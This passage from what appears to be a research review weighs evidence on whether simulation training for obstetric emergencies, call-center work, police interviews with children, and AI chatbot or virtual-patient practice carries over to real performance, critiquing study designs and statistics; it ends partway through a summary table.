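Hospitals often start training after a bad year, and the next year is likely to be better even without training, an effect called regression to the mean. A Texas hospital began its program after its newborn unit raised concerns about a rise in injuries in 2023. Saylor, Dria and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries*, report that shoulder dystocia with injury then fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of deliveries, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097). Regression to the mean would have made even a statistically significant fall hard to attribute to the training.

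These problems are worse when injuries are rare. At Papageorgiou and colleagues' own hospital in Hannover, nerve injuries fell from 7 in 48 cases (14.6%) to 1 in 23 (4.3%), but two more injured babies would have raised the second figure to 13%. Cases with oxygen shortage rose from 3 in 48 to 4 in 23, which is just as uncertain.

Trials face the same difficulty. If 1.5 babies in 1,000 have a nerve injury and training halves that number, a trial would need about 31,000 births in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomized whole hospitals. Permanent injuries affect 0.192 in 1,000 births in the UK, according to *A model-based cost-utility analysis of multi-professional simulation training in obstetric emergencies*, so a trial would need around 245,000 births per group to have the same chance of detecting a halving. Researchers combine complications into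 a single outcome to get enough events, but this can hide a real effect on one of them.

Finally, a course can become weaker as more hospitals adopt it. Southmead makes PROMPT compulsory every year and frees staff from the wards so that 95% attend. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that some Scottish units dropped core sessions, and several left out shoulder dystocia. The researchers couldn't measure how many staff had trained, but thought units were unlikely to have trained 90% within a year. An Australian state trained only about half its staff, despite support from an insurer. Time away from the ward makes up about 89% of the program's cost at Southmead, so a short-staffed hospital will find the training hard to copy even if the materials are free.

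These explanations matter most for outcomes such as low Apgar scores, which roughly halved in Bristol but did not clearly improve in Scotland. The two kinds of evidence give similar estimates for shoulder injuries. Wagner and colleagues' pooled relative risk per birth, a measure that avoids the problem of extra diagnoses, was 0.53 (0.21 to 1.26), almost the same as TOSTI's odds ratio of 0.50. Neither result is secure alone, but together with Bristol's record they make it likely that good training prevents some of these injuries. A broad improvement in newborns' health remains unproven.

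### Beyond the delivery room

For years, the standard estimate of simulation's overall effect came from *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011), which pooled 609 studies of health professionals training on manikins, surgical simulators and similar devices. Compared with no training, simulation improved skills in a test setting by about 1.1 standard deviations, behavior with real patients by 0.8, and patient outcomes by 0.50 (interval 0.34 to 0.66, from 32 studies). The effect shrinks from tests to behavior to patient outcomes, but the figures come from different studies, so the drop does not directly measure what people lose between the simulator and the ward.

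The 0.50 estimate is probably too high, because 405 of the 609 studies had no comparison group and tested the same learners before and after training. Cook and colleagues also excluded training with actors, so their estimate is weak evidence about bedside conversation.

Newer reviews draw more cautious conclusions. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* describes the evidence on deaths and serious complications as limited by small samples, single sites and short follow-up. A 2019 Cochrane review, which Papageorgiou and colleagues summarize, found 11 randomized trials of interactive emergency training, with more than 300,000 patients. The trials differed too much to pool, and training may have made little or no difference to survival.

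Zanin, Poletto and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of care for newborns and critically ill children in *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes* (2026). Only three of the studies were randomized. One randomized trial tested PRONTO, a low-cost simulation course, in Mexican hospitals with 50,589 births. After adjusting for initial differences, newborn deaths in hospital were 40% lower eight months after the training. In Tanzania, where staff practiced newborn resuscitation for three to five minutes a week, deaths within 24 hours fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000, but the study had no comparison group. A Californian program for very premature babies found no improvement. Training may help more where more babies die of problems that basic care can solve.

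Pooling before-and-after studies can also show an improvement when no hospital improved. Raeymaekers, Balant and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Simulation-Based Training on Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes in Delivery Rooms*, added up births from several studies and found that the rate of low Apgar scores fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. But the "before" total included 72,246 babies and the "after" total only 31,022. If studies of high-risk babies made up a larger share of the "before" total, the combined rate would fall even if every hospital's rate stayed the same. For blood transfusions, where the two totals were nearly equal, the rate was 3.2% both before and after.

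### When there is a right answer

In both emergency drills and difficult conversations, a clinician has to notice a cue, resist a natural but harmful reaction, and act under pressure. Clinicians need practice at resisting the urge to pull on a baby's head or to fill a silence with reassurance.

Manikin practice differs in how it corrects learners. The shoulder either comes free or stays stuck, and sensors can show how hard the learner pulled. *Studying the effects of McRoberts and neonate-focused maneuvers* (Iaconianni, Bakhri and colleagues, 2025) used a computer model to calculate how much each maneuver stretches the baby's nerves. Experts still disagree about the best order of maneuvers, but they agree that the goal is to free the baby in time with little force.

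Communication within the team falls somewhere in between. In a study that Papageorgiou and colleagues describe, 19 teams of six managed a simulated seizure. The teams that gave the right drug within ten minutes had declared the emergency earlier and confirmed instructions aloud more often. Both are almost closed skills, since the right words, such as "this is shoulder dystocia," are the same in every delivery room.

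No single sentence works for all parents whose baby has died. One mother may want every detail of what happened, while another wants the doctor to sit down and stop talking, and the first may want silence an hour later. A simulated parent can show how one person might react, but there is no anatomy to check the doctor's words against, as there is for a physical technique. Actors can also be useful in training for physical emergencies. Papageorgiou and colleagues cite a trial in which staff who trained with an actor, who could tell them how it felt to be the patient, earned higher ratings for communication and safety than staff who trained with a manikin.

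## Sales, customer service and police interviews measured on the job

Call centers, like hospitals, routinely record their work. Software times each call, and supervisors can check whether the employee gave the right answer. A company can therefore see how employees serve real customers after training, without relying on anyone's opinion of the course. Police forces often film interviews with children who may have been abused, so researchers can count the leading questions an officer asks.

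### Simulated callers against role-play

*The Impact of Simulation Training on Call Center Agent Performance* (*Management Science*, 2008) compared agents at two Fortune 50 firms. Some practiced through classroom role-play, the usual method in the industry, and others used a computer simulator. The simulator group then processed calls faster and more accurately, and its lead was larger on complex calls.

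Multichannel Merchant's *The Benefits of Simulation-Based Call Center Training*, a consultant's article evidently about the same research, gives figures for both firms. At the first firm, the two groups had the same eight days of training except for 60 to 90 minutes near the end, when one group role-played and the other used a program called StarPerformer. Afterwards, the simulator group's calls were at least 13% shorter on average. The largest gap among six types of call was 22% (168 seconds against 215). At the second firm, where the researchers measured only accuracy, the simulator group gave 8% more correct responses.

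This is a large gain from so little time, and the comparison was demanding because both groups practiced. The Chicago job seekers who used a simulator were mostly compared with people who had hardly practiced. The type of training also mattered more than agents' opinions of it. Agents who rated the simulator least useful were still faster than agents who gave role-play high marks.

However, the simulator taught more than conversation, because it ran on the agents' own phones and computer systems. They learned to "listen, think, talk and type at the same time." Role-play with a classmate doesn't teach agents which screen shows a customer's last payment. Practice with the software could explain much of the gain in speed. It could also explain the larger lead on complex calls, if those calls involve more screens. The agents could also listen to their own replies, which may be why they scored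 higher for pleasantness.

Simulators of this kind needed little ability to interpret speech. destinationCRM's *Call Center Simulators* describes one called star Trainer, which followed a script and detected when an agent had stopped talking. Some trainers had expected to take a cigarette break while it ran, but they stayed to watch the class and took struggling agents aside for coaching, which they could not easily have done while playing the customer. A simulator can therefore improve a course partly by freeing the trainer to coach.

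Multichannel Merchant doesn't report how many agents took part or how they were divided into groups. The researchers adjusted for age, education, call-center experience and attitudes to learning and technology, but if managers or agents chose the groups, other differences could remain. The figures for speed and accuracy come from different firms, so they don't show that the same agents improved in both. The accuracy figure comes from call scenarios of graded difficulty, so it may reflect performance on test calls more than with ordinary customers.

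### Trials of other uses of AI in sales

Several companies now sell AI-simulated customers that, unlike star Trainer, can respond to what an agent says. But no published randomized trial appears to have tested whether people who practice with them sell more to real customers. This gap is serious, particularly if simulated customers give in more easily than real ones.

Recent field experiments have tested AI in roles other than practice partner. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compares three kinds of seller: a model trained on sales conversations, a general-purpose model and human staff. It also describes SalesLLM, a set of 1,805 sales scenarios with a simulated customer, in which an AI model takes the place of the human learner. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments at an online retailer with between 30,000 and 13 million subjects each. In one, customer service agents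 in the Philippines received real-time translation.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Employee Performance* (Wu and Xu, 2025) is a registered trial with about 500 sales counselors at a Chinese education company. All can consult a database powered by ChatGPT, and a third receive reminders and demonstrations that encourage them to use it. The main outcome is whether parents pay for their child's next course. A trial of practice with simulated parents could use the same design, with practice sessions in place of the reminders.

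### A claim of 57% more sales

Without trials, buyers have to rely on figures from the companies that sell the training. Liveops (2026), which supplies call-center agents to other businesses, announced in a press release that agents working for an insurance company had 43% to 57% higher conversion rates (the share of conversations that end in a sale) in their first 30 days after practicing with AI-simulated customers before starting work. Passing the simulated calls was part of their certification. Liveops' *Reimagining Agent Certification with AI Simulation for Faster Readiness and Higher Quality* gives the underlying figures, which for conversion and call volume match the top of the ranges in the press release.

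| Measure | AI simulation, 30 days | Comparison, 30 days | AI simulation, 60 days | Comparison, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | 22% | 14% | 24% | 18% |
| Conversations handled | 98 | 37 | 134 | 56 |
| Scheduled work commitments kept | 83 | 50 | 124 | 63 |

The lead in conversion shrinks from 8 percentage points to 6, which is plausible if practice gives newcomers a head start that others gradually make up on real calls. But readers can't credit practice with the lead without knowing that recruits were randomly assigned to it. The press release instead compares call volume with that of "prior cohorts", earlier groups of recruits who may have worked in a different season or under different managers.

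The table suggests that something else did change. The simulator group handled more than two and a half times as many conversations as the comparison group, even though customers called in and agents could not start conversations themselves. The simulator group kept more of its work commitments, but that explains only part of the difference. If the figures are averages per agent, the simulator group handled about 1.18 conversations per commitment and the comparison group 0.74. Practice may have made agents quicker, but this 60% difference could also be due to busier phones or longer shifts.

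If the phones were busier, the callers may also have been different, which would affect the sales figures. Someone who calls for a quote is easier to sell to than someone who calls to dispute a bill. A fair test would randomly assign calls to trained and untrained agents during the same weeks, so that both groups were equally likely to get an eager buyer.

The results also cover only agents who completed the simulation-based certification. If half of all recruits would sell to 22% of callers and the other half to 6%, the average conversion rate would be 14%. If the new certification drove out the weaker half, the rate would rise to 22% even though nobody had learned anything. Losing half the recruits would be extreme, but a smaller loss could still explain part of the gain. Liveops doesn't say how many recruits started or finished. An insurer might pay for a test that screens out weak sellers,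 but screening doesn't improve anyone's skills. A fair analysis would count everyone who began, including those who never took a call.

Such a trial would need only about 25 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the sales rate from 14% to 22%. This assumes that each agent takes 50 calls and that differences between agents account for 5% of the variation in sales.

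Selection bias is worse when practice is optional. IntouchCX's *From Training to Production* reports that use of its AI role-play tool rose from 9% at launch to 18% by the end of the trial. With so few agents using the tool, those who did may have been the keener ones.

### AI feedback on real calls

AI can also help agents improve without a simulated customer. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied the call center of a large European asset manager, where each agent met a personal trainer about every two weeks. The trainer used to pick three of the agent's recent calls to discuss. Agents sometimes objected that the calls were unrepresentative, and trainers could miss weaknesses that rarely came up.

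The company then introduced a program that analyzed transcripts of every call. It labeled the topic and the agent's use of filler words and hedges such as "maybe", and measured how long the agent talked, fell silent or put the customer on hold. Only the trainers saw the results, and they decided what to pass on to agents. For example, a trainer could tell an agent that she kept putting people on hold when they asked about a death in the family, and spend the session on the rules for those calls.

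Two teams got the new system in May 2023, two more in July, and a fifth in November. The researchers compared changes in call times on teams that had the system with changes over the same months on teams still waiting for it and among veterans outside the regular training. Their data covered 147 agents and almost 188,000 calls.

Average handling time fell by about 60 seconds, or 9%, in the researchers' preferred analysis, which adjusted for agents' experience. The paper's abstract rounds this to 10%. About half of the saving came from less talking and most of the rest from less time on hold. Newer agents improved more (17%) than experienced ones (7%). Customers seemed slightly more satisfied, though this result was only marginally significant, so there is no sign that agents saved time by neglecting them.

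As in THISTLE, the Scottish maternity trial, groups started at different times, but here the company chose the order. It said it had no particular purpose in choosing it, and the teams' call times had followed similar paths before any of them started, which is reassuring. The larger problem is that there were only five teams, each with its own trainer. The researchers calculated the uncertainty as if the agents were independent, but one unusually good trainer could have improved a whole team, so the range of plausible effects is probably wider than the published one.

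Nordqvist (2026), in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study*, reports a similar gain at an American software company. Support agents who chose to consult frequent AI feedback improved on a performance measure, but adding a comparison with their colleagues reduced the gain. Here too, the agents' keenness may explain part of the gain.

Feedback on real calls avoids the problem of transfer, since the agent practices on the customers the company wants to serve. But a newcomer has no calls to review, and customers suffer from the agent's mistakes. The case for practicing with a simulated human is stronger when a mistake could do lasting damage, as in an interview with a child who may have been abused.

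### Practicing on a child who isn't real

A child's account is often the main evidence in an abuse case, and a careless question can put false details into it. Guidelines recommend open questions such as "Tell me what happened" or "Where were you standing?" They warn against questions that offer a choice of answers ("Did he push you once or twice?") or suggest one ("You were there, weren't you?"). Most trained interviewers know this advice, but many find it hard to follow when a six-year-old is silent.

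Francesco Pompedda, Pekka Santtila and their colleagues developed a simulator for practicing these interviews, described in *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children* (2022). The trainee talks to one of 16 avatars, which appear on video as children aged four or six. Half of the avatars have been abused, and half cry. A trained operator classifies each question, and the software then chooses a video reply. The odds of each kind of reply depend on the type of question and are based on experiments with real children. Open questions tend to bring out true details, and poor questions are more likely to produce false ones.

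After at most ten minutes, the trainee describes what he or she thinks happened to the child, or says there is not enough information to tell. The trainee then learns what did happen, gets feedback on four of his or her questions, two good and two bad, with the reasons, and practices rewording the bad ones. Four interviews take about 90 minutes.

Officers seldom get the first kind of feedback at work because they rarely find out for certain what happened. An officer who asks leading questions and gets confident answers could believe for years that the method works. The simulator can correct this belief because its designers decided in advance what happened.

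In the 2022 study, the researchers randomly assigned 22 Estonian police investigators to four avatar interviews with or without feedback. Among officers who received feedback, the share of questions that were of a recommended type grew, and the difference between the groups was clear by the fourth interview. Officers who practiced without feedback did not improve until they received it in a second session. Officers who asked more recommended questions also drew out more correct details and fewer wrong ones, but this mainly confirms that the avatars responded as programmed.

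### From avatars to real interviews

Two earlier experiments tested the skill in interviews with real children, though not about abuse. In *Transfer of simulated interview training effects into interviews with children*, Pompedda, Palu and colleagues (2020) trained 40 psychologists and 69 psychology students with avatars, then had them interview children who had watched a staged event. Those who had received feedback asked the children more recommended questions than those who had not. This is good evidence that the skill carries over from avatars to real children, although a child describing a harmless event has less reason to hold back.

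The Estonian investigators also handed in transcripts of their interviews with real children in cases of suspected physical or sexual abuse. Seventeen officers supplied 36 interviews, 24 from before their feedback training and 12 from after it. The average share of recommended questions rose from 48% to 59%.

| Average number per interview | Before feedback training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended questions | 82.5 | 82.0 |
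| Questions not recommended | 70.6 | 51.7 |
| Suggestive questions of both kinds | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| Invitations ("Tell me what happened") | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Yes or no answers from the child | 51.3 | 21.4 |

After the training, the officers asked fewer bad questions, but not more good ones. Invitations, the most open type, stayed rare, at about one question in 20 before the training and one in 16 afterwards. Most of the recommended questions they asked were narrower ones about who, where or when, or brief encouragements to continue. The drop in suggestive questions is still valuable, because those are the most likely to contaminate a child's evidence. Children who had not already reported abuse were about as likely to do so before and after the training, which is some evidence against the fear of some officers that open questions are unproductive. It was impossible to check whether the children's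 accounts had become more accurate.

The researchers wrote that they had demonstrated transfer to real investigations for the first time. The result is encouraging, but "demonstrated" is too strong. They had planned to compare officers who received feedback with officers who had only practiced, which would have used the random assignment. Too few officers joined, and only three interviews came from the second group after its feedback session, so they compared all the earlier interviews with all the later ones. The p-value was 0.022 on a one-sided test, or about 0.044 on a two-sided one, and the calculation did not account for the same officers supplying interviews to both sets.

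The officers also chose which transcripts to hand in. After the training, they knew which questions the researchers were looking for, so they could pick an interview that had gone well by that standard. Some of the improvement may also come from the advice, based on written guidelines, that they received at the end of each training session. Officers who had no suitable case within a month did refresher interviews with new avatars, and the improvement might have been smaller without these refreshers.

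The gain was smaller than in research where adults played the children. In a study described in the 2022 paper, teachers interviewed an avatar of a five-year-old three times in a week and then a research assistant playing a child. The share of open questions rose from 13% to 50%. The teachers had more room to improve than experienced police officers, and the two studies counted questions differently. Real cases are also harder. Even before the Estonian officers received feedback, more than 60% of their questions to the avatars were recommended types, compared with about half in their real interviews.

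How long the improvement lasts on the job is unknown. *Experience and Long‐Term Training Effects in Simulated Child Sexual Abuse Interviews* followed 31 child protection workers and 35 students, and their skills had not declined substantially four months after training with feedback. However, the researchers measured those skills only in interviews with avatars.

Police Chief Magazine's *AI and the Art of Effective Interviewing* says that avatar training transfers to "real-world interview scenarios with both children and adults". For children, the evidence comes from small studies. For adults, *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Mock Investigative Interviews with Adult Witnesses* used mock interviews, which are one rung below real investigations on the outcome ladder. A stronger trial of interviews with children is feasible because many police forces already film them. It would randomly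 assign more officers, collect every interview from a fixed period instead of letting officers choose which to submit, and have the questions scored by people who did not know which officers had trained.

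## Trials of chatbot and virtual-patient practice

After Estonian police officers had practiced with avatars, Pompedda's team could check transcripts of their interviews with real children. Trials of other computer characters rarely examine learners' conversations in real work. The conclusions they support depend largely on the test partner, the person or program a learner talks to when researchers measure the skill. Some trials use an actor or another person, but many have no test partner and only ask learners how much they have improved.

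### Noora and the video call

Noora is a Stanford University program for autistic people who want help responding when someone shares good or bad news. It reads out a remark, such as a complaint about a stressful job, and the user marks it as positive, neutral or negative, then types or speaks a reply. The language model GPT-4 judges whether the reply shows empathy and explains why. If the reply falls short, the program suggests a better one. The researchers checked the roughly 330 remarks and their suggested answers in advance, so GPT-4 only grades and comments. Each exchange ends after one reply, so Noora is more like a set of drills than a simulated friend.

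*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* (Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Noora with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. Fifteen used it for about four weeks while the other 15 waited. The target was ten exercises a day, five days a week, for a total of 200. Most users did more than 200, though one did only 55.

Before and after those weeks, each participant chatted by video for about 20 minutes with a specialist who had long experience with autistic people. The specialist mentioned at least three pieces of bad news and two of good news during the conversation. "Oh no!" counted as a suitable reply to "I had the worst day today", but "Uh huh" did not. The researchers admitted only people who replied suitably to 60% or fewer of these remarks in the first conversation.

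The Noora group's share of suitable replies rose from 17% to 51%, while the waitlist group's went from 29% to 31%. Each conversation had five remarks to reply to, so the Noora group went from about one suitable reply per conversation to two or three. The paper's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen Noora user would have improved more than a randomly chosen person on the waitlist about 84% of the time. In 28 of the 30 final conversations, the specialist did not know which group the participant was in.

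This is a striking result for a few minutes of practice a day, but two thirds of the final Noora group seem not to have been individually randomized. Because of a malfunction, the first ten people assigned to Noora saw some remarks that did not call for empathy. The researchers replaced all ten with new recruits, whom they matched with people in the control group.

The Noora group also started 12 points lower, so regression to the mean may explain part of its gain. Its lead in final scores is 20 points, with a rough 95% interval from −4 to 44. The researchers compared gains instead, which puts the lead above 30 points. The true effect probably lies between the two. The paper also reports an average gain of 37.7 points for the Noora group, but the group's average scores before and after differ by only 34.3.

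### What did the users learn?

The gain was larger with a person than in the program, although scores usually shrink when a learner moves from a simulator to a person. In the program, 10 of the 14 users with enough data improved between their first 50 exercises and their last 50, by about 13 points on average. One participant gave suitable replies to only 20% of the specialist's remarks at the start but got 88% of the first 50 Noora exercises right, so that person could already produce an empathetic reply when a program prompted one.

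Users also labeled the remarks correctly 93% of the time, so they seldom mistook bad news for good. Perhaps the practice mainly taught them that a passing mention of a headache calls for a response. In Barnett and Ceci's framework, having to remember a skill unprompted is one thing that makes transfer hard, and users may have improved at this.

The same results could also occur if Noora users had only learned to do well on the test. After a month of practice, they knew what the researchers were looking for, and a specialist who mentions a headache and then a beach weekend is easy to recognize as a test. People on the waitlist had no such hint. Recordings of unscripted conversations with friends or colleagues would help to distinguish this effect from a broader improvement in skill.

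The program's grading was good but strict. Two human raters checked 300 of its judgments and agreed with 85% of them. They found 95% of the accompanying comments satisfactory and none offensive. About a third of the users made only small gains. The researchers gave a few of these users four more weeks, and all of them improved further, but there was no comparison group.

### Three interns at a hospital

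In a second study of Noora, three autistic interns at a hospital, aged 19 to 22, used the program before or after their shifts three days a week (Dolan, 2026, *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*). Their job coaches made remarks to them during the working day, for example about a mistake or feeling overwhelmed, and noted how they replied.

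The interns started the program at different times, much as the mothers in Feldman's doll study started different skills at different times. The first intern replied with empathy about half the time before training and 75% to 100% of the time afterwards. The second intern's score rose from 29% to a consistently high level. The third tended to give short, literal answers until the researchers let him dictate his replies, and he eventually reached 90%. His case is weaker evidence that the gains followed the start of training, because his method of practice changed partway through, but it suggests that typing can interfere with practicing a spoken skill.

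These conversations were closer to ordinary life than a video call with a specialist, since the interns knew the coaches and had work to do. Still, the coaches planned their remarks, and a study of three people is too small to show how often the program would work. Neither study measured whether anyone kept a job or made a friend.

A trial of Work Chat, which simulates a workday with a virtual coworker, customer and supervisor, may provide longer-term evidence. Its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, lists communication at work and job satisfaction among the outcomes, with follow-up to nine months after random assignment. The comparison group is a waitlist, as in the Noora trial.

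### Whose idea of empathy?

Some autistic people object to the skill being taught. Autism Answers Back's *Noora*, a blog post about the trial, argues that the program trains autistic people to imitate non-autistic conversation and then counts the imitation as empathy. The post appeals to the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people both have trouble understanding each other. It points out that the trial did not measure whether the conversations felt better to the participants or left them less lonely. It also criticizes the headline of Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), which implies that autistic people lack empathy and need to be taught it.

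Koegel and colleagues wrote that many autistic people are comfortable with how they communicate and prefer accommodation to training, but that others want to change. Of 53 people they dealt with, 51 said they wanted to improve their socializing. Twenty autistic people had tried the program, Noora, before the trial and suggested changes. The researchers say that it accepts many kinds of reply.

The reply answers the charge that the researchers imposed training on people who did not want it. It does not settle whether they measured the right thing, because someone who wants closer friendships can get only a higher score. One of the paper's examples supports the blogger. When Noora said it had been feeling stressed, a user answered, "Sorry to hear that. Me too." The program marked this wrong for turning attention to the user, although the human raters thought it was fine. People often show sympathy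 by mentioning a similar trouble of their own, and a user who followed the correction might lose a good habit.

Researchers could test this disagreement by asking both people after each conversation whether they had felt understood, without telling them which participants had trained. The blogger also suggests training non-autistic people to recognize autistic forms of empathy, and at least one research team has built a similar program, with an AI character that speaks directly and literally.

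### Practice on a screen, tests with actors

MPathic-VR, a system for medical students, predates today's chatbots but was tested in a much larger trial. *Medical Students’ Experiences and Outcomes Using a Virtual Human Simulation* describes how learners talk to three virtual characters: a young woman with leukemia, her mother and a nurse. At set points the scene pauses and offers three possible replies. A motion sensor watches for smiles, nods, raised eyebrows and leaning, and the student has to show the right behavior before the scene continues. One of the two scenarios concerns cultural differences, and the other is a conversation between colleagues.

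In *Using a computer simulation for teaching communication skills* (2017), Kron, Fetters and colleagues randomly assigned 210 second-year students to MPathic-VR and 211 to a multimedia lesson on a computer. All of them later took a clinical examination in which they moved between rooms and met actors playing patients. *A scoping review on the use of virtual patients for enhancing empathy* reports, from a follow-up paper on 206 of the students, that the MPathic-VR group showed more empathy in the examination. Kron and colleagues concluded that the training had carried over to a more realistic situation.

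That conclusion is reasonable but limited. The students chose their lines from a menu in training, as job seekers do with Molly Porter, and then had to use their own words with an actor. Because both groups studied on a computer, novelty is a less likely explanation than it would be if the comparison group had attended a lecture. But the multimedia group did not rehearse any conversations, so the trial shows that practice added something to instruction, but not whether an hour with a classmate would have added as much.

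Rehearsal, a later system, uses a language model to play the other side of a quarrel. The user can try different replies, see how the argument would have gone, and get feedback based on a theory of conflict resolution. In *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2024), 40 people either practiced with the system or studied lecture material on the same theory. Each then faced a disagreement with a person working for the researchers, without the program's help. Those who had practiced used 67% fewer competitive tactics, which tend to escalate a conflict, and about twice as many cooperative ones. These differences are large, but the opponent was playing a part, and a person arguing with a spouse or a boss has more to lose.

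SOPHIE, from the University of Rochester, uses AI to simulate a patient with advanced cancer and gives automatic feedback, so users can practice the kind of conversations that Curtis's trainees practiced with actors. *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which health care students and professionals who used SOPHIE became better at showing empathy, speaking explicitly and empowering the patient. In Curtis's trial, however, trainees' improvement with actors brought no clear benefit to patients.

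### Trainee therapists and their own ratings

Studies of AI role-play partners for trainee therapists have so far mostly recorded how the trainees feel about their skill.

*The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes and insecurities* (Cecil, Kokje and colleagues, 2026) compared practice with AI patients to watching YouTube videos, a much cheaper alternative. The 87 participants were master's students in clinical psychology and trainee therapists from Germany and the UK. One group held four spoken first consultations, one a day, with animated patients who had depression, panic disorder, generalized anxiety or an adjustment disorder (a strong reaction to a stressful event). After each 15- to 20-minute session, the software scored them on five motivational interviewing techniques. The other group watched four videos of about the same length in which actors played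 a therapist and a patient.

Both groups rated themselves as more competent afterwards, by about 0.14 points on a six-point scale. The video group did slightly better on three other measures, but none of the differences was significant.

| Average change | AI patients | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated competence (1 to 6) | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Self-efficacy (10-point scale) | +0.37 | +0.56 |
| Insecurity (1 to 7) | −0.67 | −1.13 |
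| Knowledge test (0 to 100%) | +0.4 | +3.7 |

Trainees' insecurity fell after the first video, but with AI patients it fell only after the second one. Cecil and colleagues suggest that beginners learn more from watching a good example than from struggling through a conversation while using an unfamiliar program. Some participants found the live transcript confusing. The AI patients also gave useful answers even to vague questions, so trainees had little reason to phrase their questions well. That may be why their ratings of their own basic interviewing skills did not improve.

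We can't tell from these results which group would have done better with a client, because every outcome was a self-rating except a short multiple-choice test of diagnostic knowledge. We also can't tell whether either format worked, because there was no untrained group for comparison and people may rate themselves higher the second time they fill in a questionnaire. About a third of those who started dropped out.

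The CBT Trainer, an app from University College London, lets trainees practice cognitive behavioral therapy, a treatment that works on a client's thoughts and habits. Trainees talk or type to one of six virtual patients, and the app shows which competences they have demonstrated, with feedback tied to the scales that examiners use. *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient Platform (CBT Trainer)* (Zhang, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study without a control group, in which trainees could use the app as much as they liked.

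Of 92 trainees with a suitable phone or tablet, 59 practiced with the app, for a median of 45 minutes over the month. The mean was 95 minutes because a few people used it for hours. Thirty of the 31 who completed a checklist said their assessment skills had improved, but none reported progress in ethical decisions and only one in cultural competence. They rated the app 5.9 compared with role-play among classmates, on a scale where 10 meant the app was much better.

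Zhang and colleagues also report that 25 of 30 respondents (83%) agreed that their clinical skills had improved. Those 25 make up 42% of the people who used the app and 27% of those who could have used it. Users who didn't respond may have benefited too, but people who found an app useless are less likely to fill in a survey about it. One respondent called the patients "too willing to engage compared to real clients". Several valued the app as exam preparation, which is a fair use, although passing an exam is a different goal from helping a client.

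The pilot showed that many trainees will practice without being told to, which matters for a tool meant to be used in spare moments. Zhang and colleagues call for randomized trials with objective assessments.

Learners' opinions can also differ from their test results within one course. Ethical Psychology (2026) summarizes a study in which 94% of students said that AI patients had meaningfully improved their ability to identify symptoms, yet their final exam scores were about the same as those of another cohort that had used paper cases. *AI-Powered Virtual Patient Simulation versus Written Case Studies in Health Professional Students* reports that AI patients produced larger gains in knowledge than written cases, and that students discussed the cases more accurately (78% against 65%). Neither comparison ended with a conversation with a person, and a student can learn the symptoms of panic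 disorder without learning how to ask a frightened patient about them.

### When a trial finds no difference

*Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, a review, describes an early trial by Triola and colleagues of whether virtual patients can replace live ones played by actors. They taught 55 health workers to recognize psychological problems after disasters. One group practiced with four live standardized patients, and the other with two live and two virtual ones. The groups improved about equally on questionnaires. Because everyone practiced with at least two live patients, the trial only tested replacing half of them.

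*Effectiveness of Virtual Simulations Versus Mannequins and Real Persons* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pooled 27 randomized trials with 1,480 participants in medicine and nursing. It compared virtual simulation with either manikins or real people, such as actors and classmates, and found no significant difference in knowledge, procedural skills, clinical reasoning or communication. Only five trials measured communication, and all five compared virtual simulation with real people. Their pooled difference was −0.02 standard deviations, which suggests that the two worked about equally well.

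However, the 95% interval runs from −0.62 to 0.58. At the lower end, the average student trained on a virtual patient would communicate worse than about 73% of those trained with people, and at the upper end, better than about 72% of them. An interval this wide does not show that the methods are equally effective.

Jiang and colleagues also calculated that 86% of the variation in the five results reflected real differences between the trials rather than chance. Virtual practice was clearly better in the one trial with only nursing students (0.74), so it must have done worse in some of the others. A university that adopts a particular program may therefore get an effect far from the average.

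To show that virtual patients are good enough, researchers would have to decide beforehand how much worse the results could acceptably be. Suppose a university would tolerate a loss of 0.2 standard deviations in exchange for lower costs. If the two methods are equally effective, a trial would need about 390 students in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger loss. The 27 trials averaged 55 participants each, across all groups.

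Jiang and colleagues are more confident. They analyzed whether enough data had accumulated and concluded that more studies would hardly change the result for communication. But they set that analysis to detect a difference of 2.0. If the unit is standard deviations, as in their other results, that would be an enormous effect, and ruling it out would not rule out modest ones. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their finding that newer trials favored virtual practice more than older ones did.

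Lower costs could still justify the switch. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis in which virtual reality took 22% less time and cost 40% less than traditional high-fidelity simulation for the same learning. For a nursing school that cannot afford actors, the relevant comparison is between virtual patients and what it would otherwise use, which may be lectures. An older review, *Virtual Patient Simulations in Health Professions Education*, includes such comparisons among its 51 trials with 4,696 participants. According to Jiang and colleagues, it found virtual patients better than traditional teaching for skills and at least as good for knowledge. In another review, of simulators for medical communication, only four of eight comparative studies found an improvement. *Learning Motivational Interviewing in VR* notes that success in those studies seemed to depend on feedback from people.

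Jiang and colleagues used communication skills shown in simulated examinations as their outcome, so all five trials stop at the third rung of the outcome ladder. Even a perfect tie in exam scores would not show whether either method helps real patients. The tie also provides very little evidence about today's AI role-play partners, because the review's search ended in August 2024 and it mentions large language models only as a future prospect.

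### How far each trial reached

Of these studies, only the one with three interns measured behavior in the learners' own workplace, and none tested learners with a real patient or therapy client.

| Study | Learners | Comparison | Test partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noora at work | 3 autistic interns | Their own earlier replies | Job coaches at the hospital | More empathetic replies |
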